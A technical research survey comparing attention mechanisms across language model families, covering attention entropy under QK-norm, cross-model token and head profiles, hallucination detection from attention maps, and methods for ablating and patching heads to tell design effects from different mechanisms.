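H(Ā) = mean of H(A_h) + mean of KL(A_h ‖ Ā)

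where H is entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The last term is zero if all heads attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, and it grows as they diverge. It can't exceed log N.

Suppose that in one model, every head gives half its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the same 1,000 tokens. Each head's attention has an entropy of 4.15 nats, and so does the attention distribution averaged across heads. In a second model with 100 heads, each head spreads its weight evenly over 50 tokens that no other head attends to. Each head now has an entropy of 3.91 nats, but the averaged distribution has an entropy of 8.52. The second model is therefore more focused than the first when entropy is measured per head, but far more diffuse when it is measured on the average. If QK-norm weakens the shared sink and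 leaves heads attending to different places, both studies could be right.

This explanation has a limit that depends on how much Cohere pooled. The gap between the two Cohere models is 4.7 bits at 8,000 tokens, 5.5 at 32,000 and 6.5 at 128,000. Pooling all 1,024 heads can add up to 10 bits, which is more than enough. But the paper also says that it averaged across layers, and this could mean that it computed one entropy for each layer's 32 heads and then took the mean. Pooling 32 heads can add at most 5 bits. In that case, single heads with QK-norm would have to be flatter as well, by at least 1.5 bits at 128,000 tokens, and the studies would really disagree. (Pooling over several texts or question tokens would raise the limit again.)

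The models also differ in ways that could matter. Cohere measured its models after training on 750 billion tokens and fine-tuning, using prompts that ended with a question. OlmPool's models were trained on a fifth as much text, were not fine-tuned, and were measured on ordinary documents. Most of OlmPool's QK-norm models normalize per layer, whereas Cohere describes QK-norm as working along the head dimension. The sinks also differ in size. In Cohere's RoPE model, the first 10 tokens received 35 percent of the attention at 32,000 tokens, while in OlmPool the first 100 received at most about 20 percent. A large shared sink lowers the entropy of an aggregate, so removing it has more effect in Cohere's models.

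Researchers could make progress on this disagreement without training new models, because OlmPool's public checkpoints include the Llama 3 design with and without QK-norm, trained from the same initial weights. They could run both models on the same texts and compute the entropy in nats per head, per layer and over the whole model, including and excluding the first tokens. If entropy falls per head but rises in the aggregate, the disagreement comes from different definitions of entropy. If it falls in both, fine-tuning the pair on a mixture like Cohere's and measuring again would test whether the training stage is responsible.

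### The comparison that is still missing

Both studies show that a single design choice can change attention maps when the data stay the same. Neither compares circuits, the sets of heads that jointly carry out a task. A model with QK-norm could give less attention to a needle and still find it with the same kinds of heads, connected in the same way, or it could use a different method. Distinguishing these possibilities would require removing heads in both models.

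Researchers have looked for important attention heads in models that aren't matched. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looked for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B, and reports that three or four heads are necessary for the task in each. In OLMoE, removing four heads lowered the score on artificial sequences from 4.8 percent to zero, while removing comparable random heads lowered it to 1.3 percent. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that the important heads for a task that involves picking the right name had different types of attention pattern in different models. Bayram also removed retrieval heads from OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5. The models in each study also differ in training data, so none of the results can be attributed to attention design.

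Tao and colleagues intervened on matched models by shuffling key lengths, which tested what information the keys carry but didn't identify the heads that perform a task. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the OlmPool checkpoints to compare circuits.

These models would suit the purpose well. Each comes with 38 checkpoints, so a researcher could follow a circuit as it forms. Heads might also be easier to match in the pairs with shared initial weights and data order, because head 5 in one model started with the same weights as head 5 in the other. It isn't known whether the two still correspond after 140 billion tokens, but a researcher can test this. The models are too weak for demanding tasks. Continuing a repeated sequence is a more promising first task, since much smaller models can do it and the heads responsible are well understood.

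## What do unrelated models share, and what follows their architecture?

A matched pair of models can isolate one design choice, but it can't show how far the models people use agree. To study that agreement, Maiorca and colleagues (October 2026) ran 67 open models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on the same texts. The models come from different developers and differ in data, tokenizer and attention design, so anything they all share can't depend on one particular design.

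### Two totals from the same maps

For each head h and token j, the researchers average the weight that the token receives from all n positions. They multiply this by the length of what the head would write from the token, the weighting from the first section:

m(h, j) = |O_h v_h(j)| × [A_h(1, j) + A_h(2, j) + … + A_h(n, j)] / n

The results form a table with one row per head and one column per token. Summing each column gives the token profile, which records how much attention each token receives across all heads. Summing each row gives the head profile, which records each head's share of the total. Both profiles are divided by the table's total, so each sums to 1.

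Without the value weighting, all heads would get equal shares in the head profile, because every row of an attention map adds up to 1. Suppose a model has two heads, and the first puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink whose value has a length of 0.05 and the rest on ordinary tokens whose values have a length of 1. Its weighted total is 0.145. The second head attends only to ordinary tokens, so its total is 1, and the shares are 13 and 87 percent.

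The token profile needs a correction for position because early tokens have higher totals in any model. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token can receive weight from all 1,000 positions, while the last can receive it only from itself. The researchers align the models by character, as the first section described, and rank the scores. They then divide the text into 50 stretches and subtract each stretch's average rank from the ranks within it. Ranking also limits the influence of attention sinks, because the first token takes up only one rank however much weight it receives.

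### Unrelated models attend to the same tokens

The researchers used 850 texts from 17 parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. On average, a model's token profile correlated at 0.87 with the average profile of the other 66 models. When they took that average profile from a different text, the correlation was 0.02.

The figure of 0.87 slightly overstates how well individual models agree, because averaging 66 models removes their individual differences. Agreement between two single models was 0.76. The table shows the agreement for some kinds of pair.

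| Pair | Number of pairs | Correlation of token profiles |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.97 |
| Same family, different size | 22 | 0.89 |
| Pythia models that differ only in seed | 225 | 0.82 |
| Same architecture, different developer | 28 | 0.79 |
| Different developer, data and tokenizer | 85 | 0.76 |

The seed row includes models with as few as 14 million parameters, which agree less, so a better baseline is the 0.90 agreement between two seeds of Pythia-410M. Unrelated models agree slightly less than that. Sharing an architecture raises agreement by only 0.03, which is less than the spread within either group.

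Neither punctuation nor value weighting explains the agreement, since deleting punctuation raised the correlation slightly and plain attention weights gave a correlation of 0.86. Some of the agreement seems to come from the tokens themselves and not from the meaning of the text. Among Pythia models, the correlation was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 after shuffling the words, and 0.60 on random tokens. The last figure is provisional because the texts differed in length.

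An untrained model doesn't show this agreement, so the agreement isn't an artifact of the alignment. The researchers compared 28 checkpoints of Pythia-410M with the average of four trained models from other families. The correlation stayed near zero until the model predicted text better than statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens. It then rose quickly and ended at 0.84.

All of the texts had at most 2,048 tokens, so the 4,096-token windows in Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B didn't exclude any tokens from attention. We don't know whether the agreement would hold on texts longer than the windows.

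### Why similar predictions lead to similar dependence

Maiorca and colleagues explain the agreement with a theorem about influence, which measures how strongly a model's output reacts to a small change in a token's input vector. The core of the proof takes four steps:

1. Move one token's input vector by a small distance r. If the model is smooth, its output logits change by r times their slope in that direction, with an error of at most ½Mr². The constant M limits how quickly the slope can change.
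2. Suppose the logits of two models never differ by more than δ, either before or after the move. The changes in their logits then differ by at most 2δ.
3. Combine the two limits and divide by r. The slopes of the two models differ by at most 2δ/r + Mr.
4. Choose the r that makes this limit smallest, which is √(2δ/M). The slopes then differ by at most 2√(2Mδ).

With M = 1 and δ = 0.02, the slopes can differ by at most 0.4. If the models' outputs are a hundred times closer, this limit falls to 0.04.

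The proof turns slopes into a profile by adding up the size of each token's slopes over all later positions and dividing by the total. This step requires two more assumptions. Each prediction must depend at least somewhat on the latest token, so that the total isn't close to zero. Dependence on earlier tokens must also fade with distance, so that many tiny differences don't add up to a large one.

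The theorem implies that if two smooth models make similar predictions, and keep doing so when their inputs change slightly, they must depend on the same tokens to a similar degree. It doesn't constrain how the models use those tokens internally.

The theorem applies only loosely to real models. It assumes that both models receive the same input vectors, but independently trained models have their own vectors for each token, often of different widths. The researchers checked the assumptions on samples, which can't establish limits that hold everywhere. In those samples, dependence faded with distance, but so slowly that between a fifth and a third of it was on tokens more than 512 positions back.

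The theorem also covers influence rather than attention. The argument for linking the two is that a head's direct effect on a later position is proportional to its attention weight, so adding up weighted attention approximates the total effect. This approximation ignores longer routes through several layers and cancellation between heads. Cancellation was modest, at most 17 percent, in the four finished models the researchers checked. But attention tracked influence only moderately well when measured in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

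A comparison of 16 models suggests that influence doesn't fully explain why models agree on attention. The models' influence profiles correlated at 0.77 with the average of the others, while their unweighted attention profiles correlated at 0.86. If models agreed on attention only because attention tracks influence, we would expect them to agree on influence at least as well. Noise could account for some of the gap, since the researchers used an estimate of influence that required less computation for this comparison.

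They also tested whether models with closer predictions agree more. Across 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the difference in logits had a rank correlation of −0.88 with agreement on influence. For attention, the relationship held only within each group of models with the same tokenizer. The result is in line with the theorem, but all 26 pairs come from within Pythia, Qwen2.5 or SmolLM2, and models from the same family can be alike in other ways, as two Pythia models of similar size are.

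### The same tokens without attention

If the theorem is roughly right, a model shouldn't need attention in order to depend on the same tokens. The researchers therefore measured influence in four Mamba models and two RWKV-4 models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. They compared each influence profile with the average attention profile of the 67 models.

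The Mamba models had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only transformer in this test, reached just 0.50, even though its own attention is part of the average. A model with no attention thus depends nearly as closely as a transformer does on the tokens that transformers attend to.

The token profile is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. Suppose a later prediction depends on a name. One model may copy the name with a single head, another may pass it through an intermediate token, and a Mamba model may keep it in its running state. All three depend strongly on the name. We should expect any models that predict the same text well to agree on which tokens matter, even if they use different mechanisms.

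### Where heads write the most

The results for the head profile are very different. Within one model, the profile hardly depends on the text, since profiles from two halves of a set of 170 texts had a correlation of 0.99. Comparisons between models use ten depth bins. The table also includes a related measure, the length of each head's actual output.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Head share | Length of output |
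|---|---|---|---|
| A model and one trained from it | 17 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Same family | 55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Same architecture, different family | 108 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Different architecture | 2,031 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The last two rows bear directly on the confound. The pairs in both come from different families, which usually means different data and often different tokenizers. Yet agreement is 0.82 when the architecture is the same and 0.37 when it isn't. Differences in data and tokenizer alone evidently don't push agreement down to 0.37, so much of the drop has to come from something that goes with the architecture. (The small gap between 0.78 and 0.82 means little, because it reverses with the other measure.)

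It is harder to say what the models share, partly because Maiorca and colleagues count 28 architectures without defining the term. Their list of models suggests that they mean the software class a model runs on. Llama 3.1, Yi, TinyLlama, Amber, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and DeepSeek-Coder all use the Llama class, and pairs of models from these families would account for about 80 of the 108 pairs. If so, the 0.82 mostly reflects a single design.

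Such a label is also a poor guide to attention design. Amber, which copies the original Llama and uses MHA, would count as the same architecture as Llama 3.1, which uses GQA. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 would count as different architectures, although their attention designs are among the closest in the first section's table. The models with different labels also differ in many things besides attention. They include older families such as OPT and BLOOM, mixture-of-experts models, and a hybrid that is only partly a transformer.

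The ten bins also remove most head-specific information. Adding up whole layers instead of separate heads left the correlations in the table unchanged to three decimal places. The figure of 0.37 therefore describes the depths at which models write most, not whether they have similar heads.

Normalization might explain part of this even if the attention maps don't differ. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalize the output of each attention step before adding it to the model's vectors, and Llama doesn't. The head profile uses lengths from before this normalization, so a layer in Gemma 2 could write vectors twice as long, and get a much larger share, without affecting anything that follows. Comparing the lengths after normalization would test this.

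The head profile also depends on what the model is doing. The researchers use a version of it to decide how many stored keys and values each head may keep when memory is short. The heads that matter then are the ones that retrieve earlier content, so the researchers measured this version while the model repeated a text. In five models, it had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the same measurement taken while the model read the text.

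The choice of pass had a large effect in a related test on Qwen3-8B that kept a quarter of the stored entries. Memory shares based on the repeating pass gave a RULER score of 94.8, compared with 61.1 for shares based on the reading pass. Both kinds of profile were stable across texts, so stability alone doesn't show that a profile identifies the heads needed for a task.

### Which heads memorized text needs

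Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured the importance of heads by intervening on them. They gave 20 models from six families 32 tokens from the models' own training data and collected the cases in which a model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, to see how much the continuation changed. (Their printed formula counts the tokens that stay the same, although the text treats higher scores as more important, so one of the two is presumably a slip.)

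Averaging the scores in each layer gives a profile of importance over depth. The Pythia models' profiles had an average similarity close to 0.9, regardless of model size. Similarity was lower between families, and StarCoder, trained only on code, was the least similar to the rest.

The pattern resembles the one in the head profiles, but attention design doesn't easily explain the OLMo models. OLMo 1, 2 and 3 have similar importance profiles, even though OLMo 2 introduced QK-norm and OLMo 3 introduced sliding windows. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the whole training recipe (the model, the data and the training algorithm), which seems fair for models that differ in all three.

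The choice of texts is another confound. Memorization can only be tested on text a model has seen, so each family had its own test set, and the important heads vary a lot with the kind of text. In Pythia 12B, the researchers listed the most important fifth of heads for each kind of text. For two different kinds, only 15 percent of the heads on either list were on both, compared with 11 percent by chance. For two texts of the same kind, the overlap was 68 percent. Two families could therefore have different importance profiles partly because they memorized different texts.

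### A warning sign at different heads

Models may also share a signal that appears in different heads in each model. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal of hallucinations, which are statements that the source text doesn't support. They used a ratio from an earlier detector, Lookback Lens. For each head and generated token, the ratio is the average attention to the prompt divided by the sum of that average and the average attention to the response so far. A low ratio is a warning sign because the head is mostly attending to what the model has already written.

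In one example, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both wrote that a restaurant closed on Mondays was open from Monday to Sunday. Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the researchers could compare the ratio for the token "Sunday" at all 1,024 positions. Both models had heads that showed a clear warning sign, but the correlation between matching positions was 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated tokens shared by the two models, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

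This is weak evidence of whether the models work differently, because head numbers are arbitrary and even two models with identical mechanisms could have a correlation near zero.

A more informative test is whether a monitor trained on some models works on another. The researchers built a monitor, also called LEMON, that uses attention weights and the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Shuffling the heads within a layer doesn't change its score. They trained it on five of six models and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been the test model once. The table shows the average chance, in percent, that a monitor ranks a hallucinated token above a correct one, where guessing would score 50.

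| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, after matching heads between models | 57.1 |
| LEMON, but sensitive to the order of heads | 58.7 |
| Token probabilities | 59.8 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | 64.5 |
| LEMON with attention only | 65.6 |
| LEMON | 69.4 |

Ignoring the order of heads raised the score by almost 11 points, so the models seem to share a signal that isn't tied to particular head positions. The best version applies the same calculation to each head separately before combining the results, so heads don't need to be matched across models. But the shared signal in attention is modest, since attention weights added about five points to the 64.5 that LEMON scored without them.

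The six models are two each from Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, so the training set always included a relative of the test model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested LEMON on ten other combinations of model and dataset, some with models from families absent from training, such as Pythia and SmolLM2. LEMON scored 67.7 on average, compared with 53.8 for token probabilities, though token probabilities did better on Phi-4-mini. Attention therefore carries some of the same signs of error across families with different designs. Since LEMON only analyzes the attention maps, the test can't show whether the heads that carry the signal help to cause the errors.

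## How can a study tell a design effect from a different mechanism?

Most comparisons of model families, like LEMON, only analyze attention maps. These maps don't reliably show whether two heads use the same mechanism, because heads can produce the same output with different maps and do different things with the same map.

### Different maps can give the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that in long texts a head's output does not determine its attention weights. Suppose values are single numbers, and the three tokens of the example row have values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a weighted sum of 1.42, and so do weights of 0.78, 0.02 and 0.20. The second token has almost no weight in the second set, yet nothing later in the model changes.

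Real values have d entries, so the same thing takes more tokens. For a row with n weights:

1. Keeping the output the same puts d conditions on any change to the weights, one for each entry of the weighted sum.
2. Keeping the total at 1 adds one more condition.
3. If n is greater than d + 1, at least n − d − 1 independent changes meet all the conditions.
4. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight positive.

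Infinitely many rows of attention weights therefore give the same output. With a head width of 128 and a causal mask, this holds from the 130th row on. In a 1,000-token text, the last row can change in at least 871 independent directions without changing the output.

If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the weights still have little room to change, because the others can hardly shrink. The proof also covers only the step from weights to output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that queries and keys must first produce the weights, so the size of the keys matters too.

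Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of each row of attention weights that can't affect the output, and call the rest effective attention. They tried this on BERT, an older model with a head width of 64. Effective and ordinary attention were identical in texts of fewer than 64 tokens and grew less alike in longer ones. In the middle layers, the subtraction removed a large peak of attention on a separator token. Effective weights can be negative, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights remain probabilities. Neither version would make two families fully comparable, because the amount subtracted depends on head width, which is a design choice.

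### Similar maps can serve different computations

Two heads can have identical attention maps but opposite effects on the model's prediction. In a prompt that mentions Mary and John, for example, both heads might attend to "John" from the last token, but one writes a vector that makes "John" a more likely next word, while the other writes one that makes it less likely.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) was early to distinguish where a head attends from what it writes. It claims that induction heads are universal in both respects, which is a stronger claim than that the same attention pattern recurs. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that create induction heads, got worse results when it scored heads by their attention pattern alone.

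*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked the heads of four models that process images, once by where they attend and once by what they write. Between 35 and 47 of the top 100 heads were on both lists. In a model with 1,152 heads, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, about 9 would be on both by chance, so the two roles are related but far from the same. The head that ranked first for attention ranked between 33rd and 55th for writing, depending on the model.

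Heads with the expected attention map can even reduce accuracy. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu gave Pythia 1B prompts that state where two people live and then ask where one of them lives. Xu selected five heads by their attention to the right city, and removing them raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. These heads attended to the wrong city almost as much, and four of the five were mainly sink heads.

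### Adjusting the measurement

Researchers have four ways to test whether a difference between families comes from design. From weakest to strongest, they can adjust the measurement, switch a design feature in a trained model, intervene on attention heads in both models, or train matched models.

A study can adjust the measurement by removing a known arithmetic effect, as the repairs for attention sinks do, and then comparing the models again. If the difference between the attention maps disappears, design was enough to explain it, though the heads may still produce different outputs. If the difference remains, it could come from a design effect that nobody corrected for, including one that works through training.

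Adjustments based on attention weights alone also miss some heads that contribute almost nothing. Sandoval-Segura et al. (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for such heads in three model families. A score based on attention to the first token missed more than 7 percent of them on average, while scores based on the size of a head's output found them.

### Switching a feature in a finished model

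Removing Gemma 2's output cap closed most of an apparent gap between model families. The cap was applied at the end of the model, so no later layer had adapted to it. Design features inside the model are harder to remove without side effects, because later layers may have adapted to them.

In the earlier example, the learned sink in gpt-oss took 0.64 of the attention weight and left 0.36 for real tokens. If a researcher deletes the sink, the real tokens get all the weight, and the head's output becomes 2.8 times as large. The outputs of many other heads grow too, so every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training. If the model then fails, the failure shows that this model depends on its learned sink, but not that a model trained without one would use another mechanism.

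The two outcomes are therefore not equally informative. If a behaviour and the heads that produce it survive the switch, the feature wasn't necessary for that mechanism. If the behaviour breaks, the feature may have been part of the mechanism, or the rest of the model may have been tuned to it. The loss on ordinary text helps separate these cases, since a large rise points to general damage. Brief further training, as in DroPE, lets the model adapt but can also change the mechanism.

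### Intervening on heads in both models

Researchers can remove heads in both models or patch them, which means replacing a head's output with its output on a different prompt. Several details of either method can create false differences between families.

The measured effect of removing an attention head can depend on where in the layer the removal happens. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in two ways. The correct method removes the head before the layer's output matrix, while each entry still belongs to one head. The naive method removes entries after that matrix has mixed the heads. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) notes that removing a head before the output matrix also avoids the problem with shared keys and values, because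 each query head has its own output.

In Gemma 4 E4B, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) points out that from layer 23 on, later computation uses only the vectors at the last position. Patching the vectors at earlier positions in those layers therefore can't have an effect, whatever they contain. The same patch might have an effect in a model that doesn't reuse keys and values this way.

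*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads with the strongest induction attention from each of several models. This destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of what the models gained from repeated text. The same number of heads can therefore make up very different shares of the mechanism in different models, so it is better to remove heads step by step and compare the whole curves of how much of the gain is lost.

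*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) switched off 50 retrieval heads in two models and tested them on school mathematics in four languages. The average score fell by 20.5 points in Qwen2.5 7B and by 47.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen started from 24.7 and Llama from 60.7, so they lost similar shares of their scores, 83 and 78 percent. Switching off 50 random heads lowered Qwen's score by 47 percent and Llama's by 31 percent. Random heads should also come from the same layers as the retrieval heads, because removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. In one of Xu's tests on OLMo 1B, removing five random heads from the first layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average.

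*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for several variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants. The circuits often failed, even though the model was the same. A comparison of two families therefore needs identical prompts, and a difference between the families means more if it is larger than the difference between variants within each model.

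Even a careful removal experiment shows only that a head is needed. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports that removing five heads from Qwen2.5 7B damaged its arithmetic with clock times by 1.9 nats and other tasks by at most 0.5. Restoring the leading head's output on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage from removing that head. Neither result establishes that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

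Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. But copying from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.34, so the head carried something broader than the operation. In about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, covering Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, no head passed this last test. The method recovered a known reusable state in a simpler setting, so it can detect such states, though it could still miss others.

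### The same task in several families

Xu applied the same removal tests to three models with about 1 billion active parameters. In one task, the model reads that one person gave something to another and must name the recipient. Every word was a single token in all three tokenizers. The table shows accuracy in percent, then the change in percentage points after removing different types of head. The average change after removing ten random sets of heads from the same layers is in parentheses.

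| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4 | 87.8 | 58.6 |
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the recipient | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| Attend to the giver | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. The contrast between Pythia and OLMo is the most convincing. Removing the same previous-token heads from Pythia didn't change its accuracy on a task about ranges of years, so the 82-point drop wasn't caused by general damage to the model.

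The results for OLMoE depend on the measure. Removing the heads that attend to the giver left its accuracy unchanged but cut the amount by which the recipient's output logit exceeded the giver's from 3.95 to 0.95. In about 41 percent of prompts, the model ranked some other word above both names, so accuracy is a poor measure of how it ranks one name against the other. By logit difference, OLMoE looks more like OLMo.

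Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, report much more agreement between families. They studied how models recall which things belong together. Suppose a prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second prompt into the first. The new answer reveals what that vector contained:

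- "Jam" means that it pointed to the second pair in the list.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann, which the model then looked up in the first prompt.
- "Pie" means that it pointed directly to the answer.

With 20 pairs in the list, Gemma 2 2B relied on position for the first and last pairs. For pairs in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of its behaviour, and the other two methods mattered more. The same mixture appeared in nine models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, although the copying worked at different layers. A simple model of the three methods had 95 percent agreement with the predicted probabilities.

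The two studies are compatible. Xu tested which types of head a model needs, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced a whole vector and so tested what information the model uses, regardless of which heads put it there. Xu's models are also smaller. Anyone claiming that two families share a mechanism has to say whether they mean the types of head the models need or the information they use.

Other work finds the same order of steps in different families. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied prompts with a conditional rule and located the step that checks the condition. This step was about 63 percent of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 57 percent through Gemma 3 12B and 64 to 75 percent through Qwen3 8B. The answer emerged within two layers of the check in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 3 12B, it emerged two to eight layers after the check, depending on the language of the prompt. So two sizes of one family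 can differ in layout about as visibly as two families.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) used patching to find the attention heads that matter when a story character holds a false belief. In Qwen2.5 14B, heads that respond to the mismatch between belief and reality were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieve the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The two sets appeared in the same order in Gemma 2 27B and were about equally distinct in both models (correlations of 0.26 and 0.25).

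### Can researchers find the same head in two models?

Maiorca and colleagues write that specific heads are generally not identifiable across models, and cite two papers that don't test this directly. Xu compared types of head without trying to match individual ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into features, and changed only the tool's random seed. In one case from Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30 percent of their features. This shows that the tool's features can depend on its seed, but supports the claim about heads only by analogy.

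A better reason for doubt is that heads with completely different weights can compute the same thing. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows how far this goes in a standard attention layer, where one can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and undo this in the key matrix. (RoPE allows fewer such changes.)

Matching by function has produced mixed results. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues identified retrieval heads separately for eight tasks in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then removed each task's heads and tested all eight tasks. The damage caused by removing a task's heads in one model explained only 2 to 15 percent of the variation in another. The damage each task suffered was more consistent between models, with 18 to 59 percent of the variation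 explained. This could partly be because harder tasks break more easily in any model.

*Successor Heads* (2023) is a more optimistic precedent because it found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 3 into 4 in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Xu's results seem to conflict with this, since removing the five best candidates from OLMoE lowered its accuracy on such sequences by only 2 points. But Xu selected candidates by their attention to the current token, whereas a successor head is defined by its output, so his test could have missed them.

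Heads in different models sometimes match by number. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, head 10 in layer 21 ranked first for attention in all four models, and 23 heads were on both top-100 lists in every model. Two of the models are Qwen3-VL and two are InternVL3.5, which builds on Qwen3. These matches are much more likely to come from shared ancestry than from independent training runs that produced the same arbitrary numbering.

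### Training matched models

Interventions can show that two released models use different mechanisms, but not why. The cause could be attention design, training data or the random seed, since Bali and colleagues found that individual heads vary between runs. A study can attribute the difference to a design choice only if it intervenes on models with matched training, like those in OlmPool.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) is an example of such a combination, though it varied the training data and not the design. It trained models at three sizes, from 130 million to 1 billion parameters, in four versions with equal compute. It then removed the 2 percent of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. The same procedure would work for models with and without QK-norm, but the interactions in OlmPool showed that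 the result might not hold for other designs.

### A hypothetical comparison from start to finish

Suppose a researcher compares Llama 3 8B with Gemma 3 12B on a prompt of 30 random words, 2,000 filler words, and then the first 20 random words again. She uses only words that are single tokens in both models and adds each model's start token. Both models continue the random list correctly in 95 percent of cases. If one model couldn't, that alone might make their attention maps differ. She measures the attention weight from each repeated word to the word after its earlier copy. The average over all heads is 0.020 in Llama and 0.004 in Gemma.

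All the numbers here are invented. The table shows what she should expect if the models differ only in design, and what she should expect if they use different mechanisms.

| Step | Only design differs | Mechanisms differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate global from local layers and correct for sinks | The gap shrinks to the size that a change of prompts or seed produces | A larger gap remains |
| 2. Shorten the filler to 500 words | The gap shrinks, and Gemma's local layers also attend to the earlier copy | The gap remains |
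| 3. Swap what previous-token heads write | Both models change their answer in the same way | Only one does, and another intervention changes the other's answer |
| 4. Repeat steps 1 and 3 on matched models | Maps differ, but the swap works in both | The swap works in only one if design is the cause |

Only 8 of Gemma's 48 layers are global, and the local ones can't attend 2,000 tokens back, so the first step is to average over the global layers alone. That average is 0.024, close to Llama's 0.020, which supports the explanation that the attention maps differ only because of design. This result is little evidence about mechanism. Even a remaining gap would be weak evidence for a different mechanism, because QK-norm or Gemma's local layers could have changed how sharply its global heads attend.

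In step 2, she shortens the filler to 500 words so that the whole prompt fits in Gemma's 1,024-token window. This removes the window's direct effect without altering the model. She could also impose Gemma's windows on Llama and keep the prompt at its original length. If Llama still continued the list, its remaining global layers would be enough for the task. If it failed, she would learn little, because Llama wasn't trained with windows and the change itself could have caused the failure.

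**Step 3.** At least two mechanisms could produce the same final map. Suppose the list contains "cat lamp". In the usual induction mechanism, an early head attends from "lamp" to the previous token and records at "lamp" that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, an induction head matches it to that record and attends to "lamp". Alternatively, one head could locate the earlier "cat" and pass on its position, and a later head could use that position to attend to the next token. In both cases, the second "cat" attends to "lamp".

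To tell the two mechanisms apart, she swaps the outputs of the previous-token heads at "lamp" and at another word in the first list, "stone". A model with the usual mechanism should then continue "cat" with "stone", while a model with the alternative should still continue it with "lamp". As controls, she swaps the outputs of random heads from the same layers, and swaps the previous-token heads' outputs between two words that follow the same word, which should change nothing.

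If both models switch to "stone", the evidence favours a shared mechanism, even if their maps still differ. If Llama switches and Gemma doesn't, she may have missed some of Gemma's previous-token heads. Bayram showed with two detectors that this can happen. To conclude that the mechanisms differ, she needs a second intervention, on the position that the alternative mechanism passes on, to change Gemma's answer but not Llama's. If Llama switches in 90 percent of prompts and Gemma in 60 percent, both use the usual mechanism, and Gemma may also use a second one.

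She would also remove the induction heads step by step. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) did this in Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, removing up to 100 heads. The probability of the word after the earlier copy tended to fall, most clearly in the models other than Llama. Removing random heads often raised that probability, but lowered it in the base version of Gemma. Without the random-head control, she could easily mistake general damage in Gemma for evidence of an induction mechanism.

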